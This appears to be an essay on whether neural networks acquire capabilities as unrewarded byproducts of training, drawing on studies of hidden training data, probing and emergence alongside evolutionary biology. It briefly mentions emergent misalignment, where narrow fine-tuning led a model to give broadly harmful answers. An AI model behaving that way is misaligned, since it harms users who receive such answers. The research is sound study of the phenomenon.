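Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, doubts that every structure in a trained network is there because the network needs it. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she raises the possibility of "structures emerging that are not required at test time" during training. She compares them to spandrels, a term Gould and Lewontin brought into evolutionary biology. The human chin is one proposed example. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she calls such structures possible "side effects of training" and compares them to junk DNA.

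Saphra gave an example to Quanta Magazine in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Networks that classify images often develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming, performance improved. Saphra suggests that the neurons may be left over from early training. The example shows that training can produce useless structure, but it doesn't show that training produces capabilities with no function, because a neuron is a part of a network rather than something the network can do.

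### What the view predicts

If byproducts come from shared parameters and reused activations, they should be close to skills that training rewarded. For example, doubling is close to adding, and thinking about aquariums is close to talking about them. This prediction is a stricter version of Nolfi's rule about indirectly linked skills.

Byproducts should also need few parts of their own. The linear model needs no extra parameters to add 1 and 1, and only two to subtract. The calculation about chance in the previous section still applies to any parts that no rewarded skill uses.

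If a byproduct shares machinery with a rewarded skill, disabling that machinery should damage both. Nadaf found something like this by blocking a small set of directions in the activations throughout fine-tuning. This reduced broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being fine-tuned on.

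Finally, byproducts should vary with the architecture and the starting parameters, even when the training data are the same. A rewarded skill should vary less, because the loss pushes every network that can learn it toward it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers some evidence about starting parameters. The researchers took two saved copies of the open model OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens later, and trained both by reinforcement learning on the same answers with the same random rewards. The rewards held no information about which answers were correct, and any accidental pattern in them was the same for both copies. The two copies still learned differently, so the difference must have come from the models themselves. This fits the formula, in which both gradients depend on the current parameters, but it does not show that either copy gained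 a capability.

### Whether "byproduct" can explain anything

Critics can object that it is too easy to call a capability a byproduct. A defender of the view can do so whenever a capability has no apparent use, and can nearly always find some rewarded skill that it resembles. Saphra calls explanations that assume a use "just-so stories" for the same reason, and the complaint applies equally to explanations that assume no use.

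One of Saphra's own cases shows how the byproduct label could have misled. In language models that learn by filling in missing words, certain parts link verbs to their subjects and objects. Across 25 separately trained models, the strength of this pattern did not correlate significantly with either the loss or scores on a grammar test, as one would expect of an idle byproduct. But when Saphra and her colleagues suppressed the pattern throughout training, the models' grammar remained poor. They could reject the byproduct explanation because it implied that suppression would do no harm.

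The prediction about closeness can fail too. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained small models on codebooks that assigned a code to each of 40 symbols. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the encoding exercises. The models could recite the definitions from memory, and they could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in the prompt. When they had to encode those symbols from memory, their accuracy was close to zero. After practising 19,800 reversals of facts, such as answering "Who taught Aristotle?" after learning that Plato taught Aristotle, the models also failed on 200 held-out reversals.

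These failures are strong evidence against the idea that a network automatically gains every easy consequence of its skills. To a person, encoding from a remembered definition seems a tiny step from encoding from a written one. Lampinen and colleagues explain the failure much as a defender of the previous section's view would: nothing in training pushed the parameters to store the information in a form the new task could use. But their models did fairly well on reversals in another dataset, in which similar things had similar properties, and did worse when the researchers weakened those associations. The closeness of two tasks must therefore depend on how much they overlap inside the network, which can be very different from how close they are logically or seem to a person.

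That makes the view harder to apply, since nobody can judge the overlap from a description of two tasks. It also lets researchers answer the objection by measuring ∇A·∇B before they know whether a capability will appear, as Nadaf did for harmful answers. For a capability that develops over a whole pre-training run, they would have to repeat the measurement on many saved copies of the network, because the alignment can reverse during training. It would no longer be plausible to call a capability a byproduct if it appeared even though the gradients never aligned, or if it was elaborate and turned up in very different architectures with no closely related rewarded skill.

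## The view that apparent cases have a hidden cause or are not capabilities

Anyone who calls an ability a byproduct has to show that training never rewarded it and that the system really has it. Sceptics think many reported cases fail one of these checks. Sometimes the training data contained examples of the skill that nobody had noticed, so training did reward the ability. Sometimes the researchers' test produced the apparent ability. For instance, a probe learned to do the task itself, and the researchers credited the network.

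The best evidence for unnoticed examples in the training data comes from translation. Early large language models could translate even though their developers had not deliberately included translations, and models supposedly trained only on English did surprisingly well in other languages.

### Foreign text in English corpora

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked whether the training text of three "English" models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, was really English. They ran a language classifier over each line of the corpora, sampling the largest. About 0.78% of RoBERTa's training text and 0.22% of T5's was in other languages. These shares are small, but the corpora are very large, and each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of non-English text. T5's corpus contained such text even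 though its makers had already filtered it for English.

They then tested the models in about 50 languages. RoBERTa labelled parts of speech more accurately in languages that had more text in its training data, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes. A language's similarity to English correlated less closely with accuracy. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and nearly absent for T5, probably because these models replace many characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder.

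A correlation cannot show that the foreign text caused the ability. A language that is common on the web may be easier for other reasons, such as sharing many words with English. The direct test would be to retrain the models on text verified as English, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer consider this nearly impossible because the corpora are too large for people to check and classifiers make mistakes. In a corpus of stories, about a quarter of the lines that Blevins and Zettlemoyer inspected after a classifier had labeled them foreign were English, many of them snippets of dialogue.

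### Translations in PaLM's training data

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had trained on 780 billion tokens. They divided the text into passages and tagged the language of every token. They classed 1.4% of passages as bilingual, meaning that they contained sustained stretches of English and of another language. Within these, they used a separate model to match sentences with the same meaning. They found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of all passages, and more than 30 million pairs in total across 44 languages.

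The pairs were good enough to train a translation system. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary French-to-English system on 3.3 million of them, and it scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

To find out whether PaLM's ability depended on these passages, they trained smaller versions of the model with and without them. The passages made up 0.5% of the training examples, and were replaced with other bilingual text to keep the amount of training the same. Removing the passages lowered the average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1 in the model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 24.0 to 22.2 in the model with 8 billion. Adding five sample translations to the prompt raised all the scores,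 but removing the passages still lowered them from 14.8 to 8.9 in the smaller model and from 30.4 to 27.4 in the larger one.

The smaller drop at 8 billion parameters has two plausible explanations. A larger model may learn more from the few translations the filter missed, or it may get part of its ability from text that contains no translations. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text the filter had classified as English still scored 17.3 without sample translations, but only for languages in the Latin script. This result fits both explanations, because similar spellings help a model that has seen no translations, and classification errors would have let some foreign text through. Nobody retrained the full PaLM without the translations.

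### Training without bilingual documents

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a more thorough version of this experiment. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). For some of the models they first removed every document that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the total. Only 14% of the mixed documents were translations, such as holiday listings in two languages and theses with two abstracts. Most of the others switched between languages without translating, as people do in online forums. The averages below cover all three language pairs in both directions, with five sample translations in the prompt:

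| Training text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Translations put back | 20.2 |
| Language-switching documents put back | 12.4 |

Most of the ability to translate came from roughly 0.3% of the documents. A model trained without them often repeated the English when asked for German, and its German translations left out details. For example, it left "immediately" out of its translation of "The students should receive a grant immediately".

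Other abilities depended much less on mixed documents. Removing the documents lowered the score from 30.4% to 27.5% on a test with the passage in one language and the question and answer in another. The score rose slightly on a similar test in which only the question was in a different language. Scores for reasoning and comprehension barely changed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because many of those tests use one language at a time, and the models had read plenty of text in each. On the paraphrase test, which has two possible answers, every version of the model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

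The models' activations give better evidence. Shao and colleagues matched each sentence in one language to the sentence in the other with the most similar activations. In a middle layer, this found the correct translation 93.7% of the time for models trained on everything and 92.5% for models trained without mixed documents. For single words, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, also found that languages shared representations to a similar degree without translated text. Translations seemed at most to speed up this sharing early in training and to reduce the number of neurons that served only one language.

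Unnoticed translations therefore explain most of these models' ability to translate, but not why sentences in different languages produce similar activations. That similarity may still have a function in training. If a network uses the same parameters for facts about dogs in English and in German, it has more parameters left for other things, and its loss may be lower in both languages. That would make the shared representations instrumental. The 9.8 points of BLEU that remained without mixed documents are a better candidate for a byproduct, if the filter removed nearly all the translations. Stray translations are hard to avoid. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports small amounts of them in a nine-language training set, although the researchers had not deliberately added any.

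### Tracing an ability to particular documents

Researchers can search for translations because they know what a translation looks like. For most abilities they do not know which documents might have helped, so they estimate it from gradients. Giving a training example z slightly more weight changes the trained parameters in proportion to −H⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If f measures the ability, the effect of the example on f is therefore proportional to

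I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

This is the dot product that determines whether a training step affects an untrained task, with an added factor, H⁻¹, that corrects for the curvature of the loss.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used this method on induction heads. An induction head is a part of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Researchers believe that these heads help models learn from examples in a prompt, an ability that surprised many people because no one had designed training to produce it. In small Pythia models, the most influential training examples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, database entries and a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. When Chen and colleagues retrained the models without the most influential examples,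 at most 10% of the data, the heads developed later. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. The models' ability to learn from the prompt rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

However, the heads eventually became about as strong as before, and they began to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples, so the reward for continuing patterns must be spread over much of the corpus. This hidden cause is of a different kind from PaLM's translations, because the relevant text was easy to see but nobody had thought of it as training for anything.

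Other attempts have to work without the original data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) links the features behind emergent misalignment to particular kinds of document, but it uses an open corpus in place of the models' undisclosed training data. The researchers lacked the computing budget to retrain a model without those documents, so the link is a correlation. *NanoKnow* (2026) notes that much of the work relating abilities to training text has studied models whose training text is unknown. Outsiders cannot check whether anything in Claude's training rewarded reports of altered activations, for the same reason.

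### Information that a network carries without needing it

Sceptics also question whether some of the apparent abilities exist. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested a common inference. Researchers would train a network on a language task, then train a probe to read a property such as tense from its activations. If the probe succeeded, they concluded that the network used the property for the task.

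The networks were trained on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between answers. This left 69,652 of the original 392,702 training pairs. They made a similar dataset in which every subject was singular, and another in which every object was singular. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs from the full dataset. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense, or singular from plural, in a separate set of sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

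The probes did almost equally well in both cases. One explanation was that the networks had not started from scratch. Each began with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, which came from earlier training on a large body of text. Tense and number are useful in that earlier training, because they affect which words appear together. So Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with random embeddings. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the architectures:

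| Property | Pretrained embeddings, property varied | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random embeddings, property varied | Random embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Much of the information the probes detected therefore came from the embeddings. An experimenter who considered only the inference task would have called this information an unrewarded byproduct, though an earlier stage of training had probably rewarded it. But the probes still beat chance with random embeddings, whether or not the property could help with the task. These figures do not show how much of that remaining information is due to training, since untrained networks can also contain informative activations and units that respond selectively.

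Ravichander and colleagues also built a controlled artificial task. The network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to determine whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a probe of its activations still detected whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer.

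The network reads a string one letter at a time and updates its activations after each letter, so information about a c stays in the activations unless something erases it. Training did not favor erasing it as long as the network had enough units to hold it along with what the task required. Networks with fewer units still solved the task, but their activations contained less information about the c.

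Removing the c deliberately was also difficult. The researchers trained a second classifier to find the c while training the network to defeat that classifier. In one run the classifier did no better than chance, yet a new probe trained afterwards found the c 95.3% of the time. The removal test can therefore mislead, because information can remain in a network after one method of reading it has failed.

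The experiments support the claim by believers in byproducts that networks carry information they don't need. But information that a probe can decode is not necessarily a capability of the network. The network never used the information about the letter c and had no output for reporting it. One can say that the network and a trained probe together detect the letter, as long as one counts the probe as help and asks how much it contributed.

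In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to answer that question. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns or verbs. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary label instead, and an identical probe has to learn those labels from the same activations. It can succeed only by memorising each word's label. To use invented figures, if the probe scored 97% on the real task and 95% on the control, its success on the real task would be little evidence of how the network represents grammar. If it scored only 60% on the control, memorisation would be a much less likely explanation for its success on the real task.

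Control tasks measure only what the probe contributes. Finding out whether training put the information there requires comparisons like those with random embeddings and constant tense. Finding out whether the network uses the information requires changing the activations and observing the effect on its output.

### Sudden improvement and the choice of score

The way researchers score a test can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews the claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. For example, accuracy at three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The paper also describes a 2023 study by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, which found that some of these jumps turn into gradual improvement under a more continuous score.

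If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers then correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% on single digits. The last model was also 13 times as large as the one before it, which makes the large improvement between them less surprising. Real errors are not independent, however, and Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies have questioned whether the underlying improvement is smooth in general.

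This criticism weakens claims about suddenness more than claims about function. It shows that an ability may have been developing in small models that seemed to lack it. That is what one would expect if training had rewarded the ability throughout, but it does not show that training did so. Tests can also understate an ability. When Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate out of English, they got much better results by naming the target language in that language ("Français") instead of in English, mainly because the model then answered in the right language more often.

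Krakauer and colleagues also consider claims that language models have capabilities nobody trained them for. These claims depend on the assumptions that the capability is new and general, that it does not rely on memorised text or other shortcuts, that simpler models lack it, and that nobody could have expected it from the training data and the model's size. They write that none of these assumptions "has been conclusively verified". They also suggest that language may work rather like a programming language, so that training on enough of it implicitly programs a model to do many things nobody specified.

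Conclusive verification is a demanding standard, and a claim that fails to meet it may still be true. Researchers have not conclusively verified the opposite assumption either, that training rewarded each of these capabilities. The review is best read as a list of things to check, some of which bear more on whether a capability is surprising than on whether it serves a function.

### When a hidden reward explains too much

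Web text contains at least a faint trace of almost everything people do. A sceptic can therefore always suppose that an ability helped predict some training document, or that a filter missed the relevant examples. If any trace is enough to explain an ability, no evidence could count against the explanation.

A sceptic who takes this view also has to stop arguing that skills rare in the training data are unlikely to be learned. Anyone who attributed an elaborate ability to a few sentences among hundreds of billions of tokens would have to explain why so weak a signal was enough. PaLM's ability to translate does not raise this difficulty, because translations appeared in one in 200 of its training examples.

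The explanation can be tested if its defenders name the documents in advance and predict what will happen without them. Shao and colleagues ran this test by removing mixed-language documents. Translation became much worse, as the explanation predicts, but the similarity between sentences in different languages changed little.

A stronger test would use a training set that could not have contained the skill. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, before digital computers existed. They gave it and other models trained on text from the same period a few Python functions as examples and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share of the problems, and that share rose slowly with model size. All the correct programs were one line long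 or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that shifts letters five places forward in the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that shifts them back.

Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. One correct answer in 100 attempts could also be luck, particularly when the answer differs from the prompt by a single character. Even if the models can do this reliably, the prompt supplied the Python, and training on old books rewards continuing a pattern with a suitable change. The result therefore looks like a small byproduct close to a rewarded skill. Some later text must also have got past the training set's filter, because the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

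Researchers can avoid such leaks by generating all the training data themselves. An ability would then count against the sceptics if the network showed it in its own output, without a trained probe, on tests unlike any training example, and if an untrained network lacked it. The two-weight model that learned to add meets most of these conditions on a trivial scale, and it had only two training examples, so none could have gone unnoticed. A sceptic can accept this case or call it the same skill applied to new numbers, but either way has to argue that nothing much more elaborate arises in the same way.

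## What biology says about traits without a function, and whether it carries over

Biologists have argued since the 1960s over how many of an organism's traits were selected for their function and how many are by-products of something else. Like training, natural selection has no foresight and favours whatever improves a score, in this case the number of surviving descendants. Researchers have counted the unselected abilities that arise as by-products in one biological system, the chemistry cells use to digest food.

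### When to call a trait an adaptation

In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, George Williams called adaptation a "special and onerous concept" that biologists should use only when they had to. He kept the word "function" for what selection built a trait to do, and called the trait's other useful consequences "effects". For example, a fox that walks to a henhouse through deep snow packs down a path, which makes its next trip easier. Packing snow is an effect of the fox's paws, not their function, because paws shaped for walking would do it anyway.

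Williams looked for special design as evidence that a trait has a function. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists the hallmarks of special design as complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. The more features of a trait suit it to one job, the less likely it is that those features arose by chance or as a byproduct. People who doubt that training produces elaborate capabilities that serve no function rely on much the same reasoning.

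Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that many biologists were less strict than Williams. The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel. Any dome on rounded arches creates these spaces, but the mosaics in the four spandrels fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin compared biologists who assume a purpose for every trait to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles.

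Gould and Lewontin's main complaint was that these biologists never let an explanation fail. David Barash had placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less often, their own mates. Their attacks declined with each later test. Barash inferred that males guard against adultery only while they can still lose paternity. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have got used to the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, no male attacked his mate. The team then suggested that replacement mates were scarcer in that species, so attacking a mate was too risky.

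Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider, among other alternatives, that a trait might follow from the way a body grows. Many clams and their relatives have chevron patterns in their shells. The pattern seems to do nothing in most species, some of which live buried in sediment where no animal can see it. In a few species it has a use, such as camouflage, and it varies much less between individuals in the camouflaged species. This fits the prediction that byproducts in neural networks vary more than rewarded skills.

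Gould and Lewontin also warned against assuming that every part with a name is a trait with its own explanation. The human chin, for example, is where two regions of the growing jaw meet, and it may never have evolved as a separate trait. It is similarly unclear whether doubling is a capability of its own or just part of adding.

### Traits that find a use later

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, gave biologists their first word for traits that help an organism now but arose for another role, or for none. They called these traits exaptations and reserved "adaptation" for traits that selection built for their current role. Darwin had already described an example. The unfused skull bones of a young mammal help its head through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have unfused skulls too.

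Gould and Vrba were most interested in traits that began with no function. Female spotted hyenas have a clitoris as large as the male's penis, and hyenas sniff each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, concluded that the organ probably evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that selection had favoured large, dominant females with high levels of androgens, hormones that also enlarge the clitoris, and that the greeting came later. They cited a 1979 study that found as much androgen in females' blood as in males'. They admitted that the reverse was also possible, with the greeting first and dominance as the byproduct.

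Later evidence complicated the idea that the enlarged organ in female hyenas is a byproduct of high androgen levels. In work published in 1998, Christine Drea and her colleagues gave pregnant hyenas drugs that block androgens, and the daughters still developed the enlarged organ. A byproduct explanation can be as plausible as an adaptive one and still be incomplete or wrong.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised the architectural example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A dome on arches leaves corners to fill, but builders could fill them in several ways. He thought the builders of St Mark's chose smooth, curved surfaces partly because these display mosaics well. He also argued that biologists need to reason about good design even to discover constraints, since they can recognise a departure from the best design only if they know roughly what that design would be.

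Buss and colleagues accept that evolution produces byproducts, such as the whiteness of bones, which comes from calcium that selection presumably favoured for its strength. But they insist that a byproduct explanation needs its own evidence. Anyone who proposes one has to name the adaptation that the trait comes with and explain why the two go together, as one can for the belly button and the umbilical cord. This is a good rule for neural networks too. Someone who calls the ability to detect altered activations a byproduct should be able to say which rewarded skill it comes with and what machinery the two share.

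Buss and colleagues also separate byproducts from noise, such as tiny bumps in the glass of a light bulb that have no connection to its design. They criticize Gould for using "exaptation" inconsistently. By his own definition an exaptation has to help its owner reproduce, yet he also seemed to apply the word to reading and writing. Others would drop the word altogether. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) argues that penguins' wings are older structures that selection modified for swimming. Gould and Vrba had allowed for such modifications, calling them secondary adaptations, but the objection shows how hard it is to separate exaptation from adaptation in a trait with a long history.

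### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober clarified part of this dispute in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) using a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube divided by shelves with holes in them, and the lower shelves have smaller holes. The tube contains balls of different sizes, and the smallest balls are all green. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because only size determines which balls fall through.

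In these terms, training the toy network in the first section involved selection for adding and selection of doubling, which came with adding. The removal test changes only the capability, just as repainting changes only the colour.

The distinction is less useful when two descriptions agree on every training example, as "add the two numbers" and "add them unless they are equal" did for the toy network. It can show that training did not reward doubling, but only the network's inductive bias explains why the network learned it anyway.

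### Counting unselected abilities in metabolism

Individual examples such as hyenas and skulls cannot show how common byproducts are. Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, studied metabolism, where byproducts can be counted. A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that turns food into the molecules the cell is made of. Barve and Wagner asked whether a network that has to sustain a cell on one food, such as glucose, can usually sustain it on others as well.

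They predicted what a network can live on with a method called flux balance analysis. Let S be a table with a row for each chemical and a column for each reaction, whose entries give the number of molecules that the reaction makes or uses up. Let v be the list of reaction rates. The method finds

max cᵀv, subject to Sv = 0 and a ≤ v ≤ b,

where cᵀv is the rate at which the cell produces new cell material. The condition Sv = 0 ensures that no chemical piles up or runs out inside the cell, and a and b are the lowest and highest rates that each reaction allows. If the network can make all the necessary molecules from a food, it can live on that food.

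Barve and Wagner started from the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has 1,397 reactions, not counting those that carry chemicals in and out of the cell. At each step they added a random reaction from a list of 5,906 known ones and deleted another at random, accepting the deletion only if the network could still keep a cell alive on glucose. They saved the result after every 5,000 swaps, until they had 500 networks that had little in common except this ability. They did the same for 49 other carbon sources, then tested every network on the carbon sources it had not been required to use.

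Ninety-six percent of the glucose networks could also live on at least one other food, and the average was 4.86 others. Networks that had to live on acetate could use an average of 9.75 others, while those that had to live on deoxyadenosine, a component of DNA, could use only 0.1. Networks with more reactions could use more foods.

These abilities pass the test for having no function, because nothing in the procedure rewarded them. But the networks probably contained many reactions they did not need to use the required food. Some of the extra abilities may have come from spare reactions that happened to be useful, which would make those abilities closer to noise than to byproducts.

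Hosseini and Wagner (2016), in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, could separate the two. They studied a core set of 51 reactions, few enough to cover all 2⁵¹ (about 2 × 10¹⁵) combinations. To save computing time, they relied on the fact that a network that cannot live on a food still cannot after losing reactions. Each of ten foods could support between about ten million and a billion combinations. They then picked out the minimal networks, in which every reaction is essential for living on the required food. If such a network can also live on another food, it does so using only reactions it needs for the required one.

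| Required food | Minimal networks | Share that could live on another food |
|---|---|---|
| Fructose | 146 | 100% |
| Glucose | 161 | 96% |
| Lactate | 180 | 80% |
| Malate | 456 | 39% |
| Acetate | 76 | 21% |
| α-Ketoglutarate | 970 | 8% |

True byproducts are therefore common for some foods and rare for others. Spare reactions also make a network more likely to be able to live on another food. When Hosseini and Wagner added five reactions to the minimal acetate networks in every possible way, the share that could do so rose from 21% to over 60%.

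Most byproducts were also close to the required ability. Among networks that could live on glucose, 97.5% could live on fructose, a similar sugar that cells break down by nearly the same route. Only 11.7% could live on malate, and fewer than 10% on any of the other seven foods. The relation was often one-sided. For example, a third of the networks that could live on acetate could also live on glucose, but only 0.23% of the glucose networks could live on acetate. Living on acetate takes at least 30 of the 51 reactions, while living on glucose takes as few as 23, so in this pair the more demanding ability came with the easier one far more often than the reverse.

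Both studies measured what networks could do, not what evolution has done. They gave every viable network equal weight, although evolution reaches some far more easily than others. They also assumed that cells could take in all the foods and would use each enzyme when needed. Barve and Wagner tested only foods that *E. coli* can live on, which are not a random selection of chemicals. Researchers outside the project told Quanta Magazine (2013) that the work was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least in this system. Wagner made a stronger claim in a Santa Fe Institute announcement (2013), saying that "exaptations exceed adaptations several-fold". The calculations support that only for *potential* exaptations, and Hosseini and Wagner later wrote that their method could not determine how often exaptations occur in the evolution of metabolism.

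Adaptation can also explain complex abilities that seem to require useless intermediate steps. Szappanos, Fritzemeier and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion*, studied pairs of reactions that *E. coli* would need together to use a new nutrient. In 40% of 538 such pairs, one reaction was useful on its own in a different environment, so selection could favor the two steps one after the other as the environment changed. But many pairs shared the same first step, and this route opened up only 8.5% of the 118 environments that required two new reactions.

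Szappanos and colleagues also tested the idea on living bacteria. In about 10¹¹ ordinary *E. coli* cells, they found none that could grow on either ethylene glycol or the related chemical propylene glycol. They then made the bacteria produce more of one enzyme, which let them grow on propylene glycol. About two in every hundred million of these cells later became able to grow on ethylene glycol too. The first ability was not enough to produce the second, but it supplied part of the machinery, so less had to arise by chance. Szappanos and colleagues present this as an alternative to non-adaptive evolution. It still depends on machinery that was useful for one thing turning out to be useful for another, so their disagreement is with theories in which the intermediate steps have no use.

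### When a function ends

The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, shows that an ability can be lost once it stops being useful. Populations in rivers have normal eyes, while several populations in dark caves are blind. Cavefish embryos still begin to grow eyes, which then degenerate.

Biologists have proposed several causes for the loss of eyes in cavefish. Selection no longer removes mutations that damage the eyes, so these mutations can accumulate. Losing eyes also saves energy. Damian Moran and his colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision takes about 15% of the resting energy of a one-gram fish. Some of the genes involved also have more than one effect, so a change that gives the fish more taste buds, which help it find food in the dark, also shrinks its eyes.

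In 2007, Meredith Protas and her colleagues crossed cavefish with surface fish and found evidence that selection had favored smaller eyes in the cave. At every place in the genome that they linked to eye size, the cave version made the eyes smaller. If chance alone were responsible, some cave versions should have made them larger. For pigment cells, which cavefish have also largely lost, the cave versions had effects in both directions, as one would expect from chance. The same animal can therefore lose two traits for different reasons.

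### Reading and music

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, did not believe that it had built the human brain. Selection can build only for immediate use, and he thought that people in what he called savage societies had brains as good as his own but did not use most of their capacity. According to Gould and Vrba, Darwin realized, as Wallace had not, that a brain built by selection for some complex set of tasks can do many others because of the way it works.

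Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until the last few centuries, so selection has had little time to produce adaptations for it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading takes over parts of the brain that evolved to recognise objects and faces. But children need years of teaching before they can read, so the closest parallel in AI is a skill that further training can easily add to a network. Reading is much weaker evidence that networks acquire finished abilities without being trained in them.

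Music is harder to classify, because people in every known society make it and children take to it without much teaching. Steven Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake" in 1997, meaning that we enjoy it because it stimulates abilities that evolved for other things, such as language. Others think selection favoured it, perhaps because it attracted mates, strengthened groups or calmed infants. Its universality does not settle the question, because by-products such as the belly button can be universal too.

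### Evolution and training compared

Anything an animal does can affect its reproduction. An ability that a bird uses only once, in a harsh winter, may determine whether it leaves any descendants. A network's training loss, however, depends only on its outputs on the training examples. People then test and use the network in many situations that training left out, so functionless capabilities are more likely in networks than in animals. The difference is smaller for a model that learns to predict a large part of the Internet, since almost any skill that people write about lowers its loss a little.

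Evolution is much cruder than gradient descent at assigning credit. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a useless gene can spread because its neighbour is useful. Gradient descent assigns credit to each parameter separately, so useless machinery is less likely to spread through a network than a useless gene is to spread through a population. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect. In its simplest form, a model writes a whole answer and receives a single score, and training makes every token of a high-scoring answer more likely, including any pointless remarks. Over enough answers this effect should cancel out, since pointless remarks also appear in low-scoring answers, but with few answers some could become habits.

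An unused trait is usually a burden to an organism. Free-living bacteria soon lose genes they don't need, partly because, as Szappanos and colleagues note, their mutations delete stretches of DNA more readily than they add them. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of parameters and does the same multiplications whether or not a capability is in use. An idle capability is a burden only if the training method penalises large parameters or another capability needs the same ones. Functionless capabilities should therefore survive more easily in networks than in organisms, although this doesn't make them more likely to arise in the first place.

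Chance plays a larger role in evolution than in training. Gould and Lewontin cite a standard result that a new mutation which increases reproduction by a small fraction s has a probability of only about 2s of becoming established. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98 times out of 100. In small populations, chance can also establish useless or even harmful genes. Gradient descent doesn't depend on lucky mutations, and it doesn't move the parameters in directions that leave the loss unchanged. Functionless capabilities that arise by chance during training should therefore be rarer than their biological counterparts. But a large network starts with billions of random parameters, which may already give it some capabilities before the first training step.

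The best reason to expect byproducts in both animals and AI systems is that traits are linked. Gould and Lewontin describe a calculation from mouse-breeding experiments in which selection for body size alone also changed brain size. Brain weight rose roughly as the 0.35 power of body weight, so mice bred to be twice as heavy would have brains about 27% heavier. A neural network's abilities are probably linked more densely than an animal's, because they share parameters, whereas an animal's organs develop partly separately.

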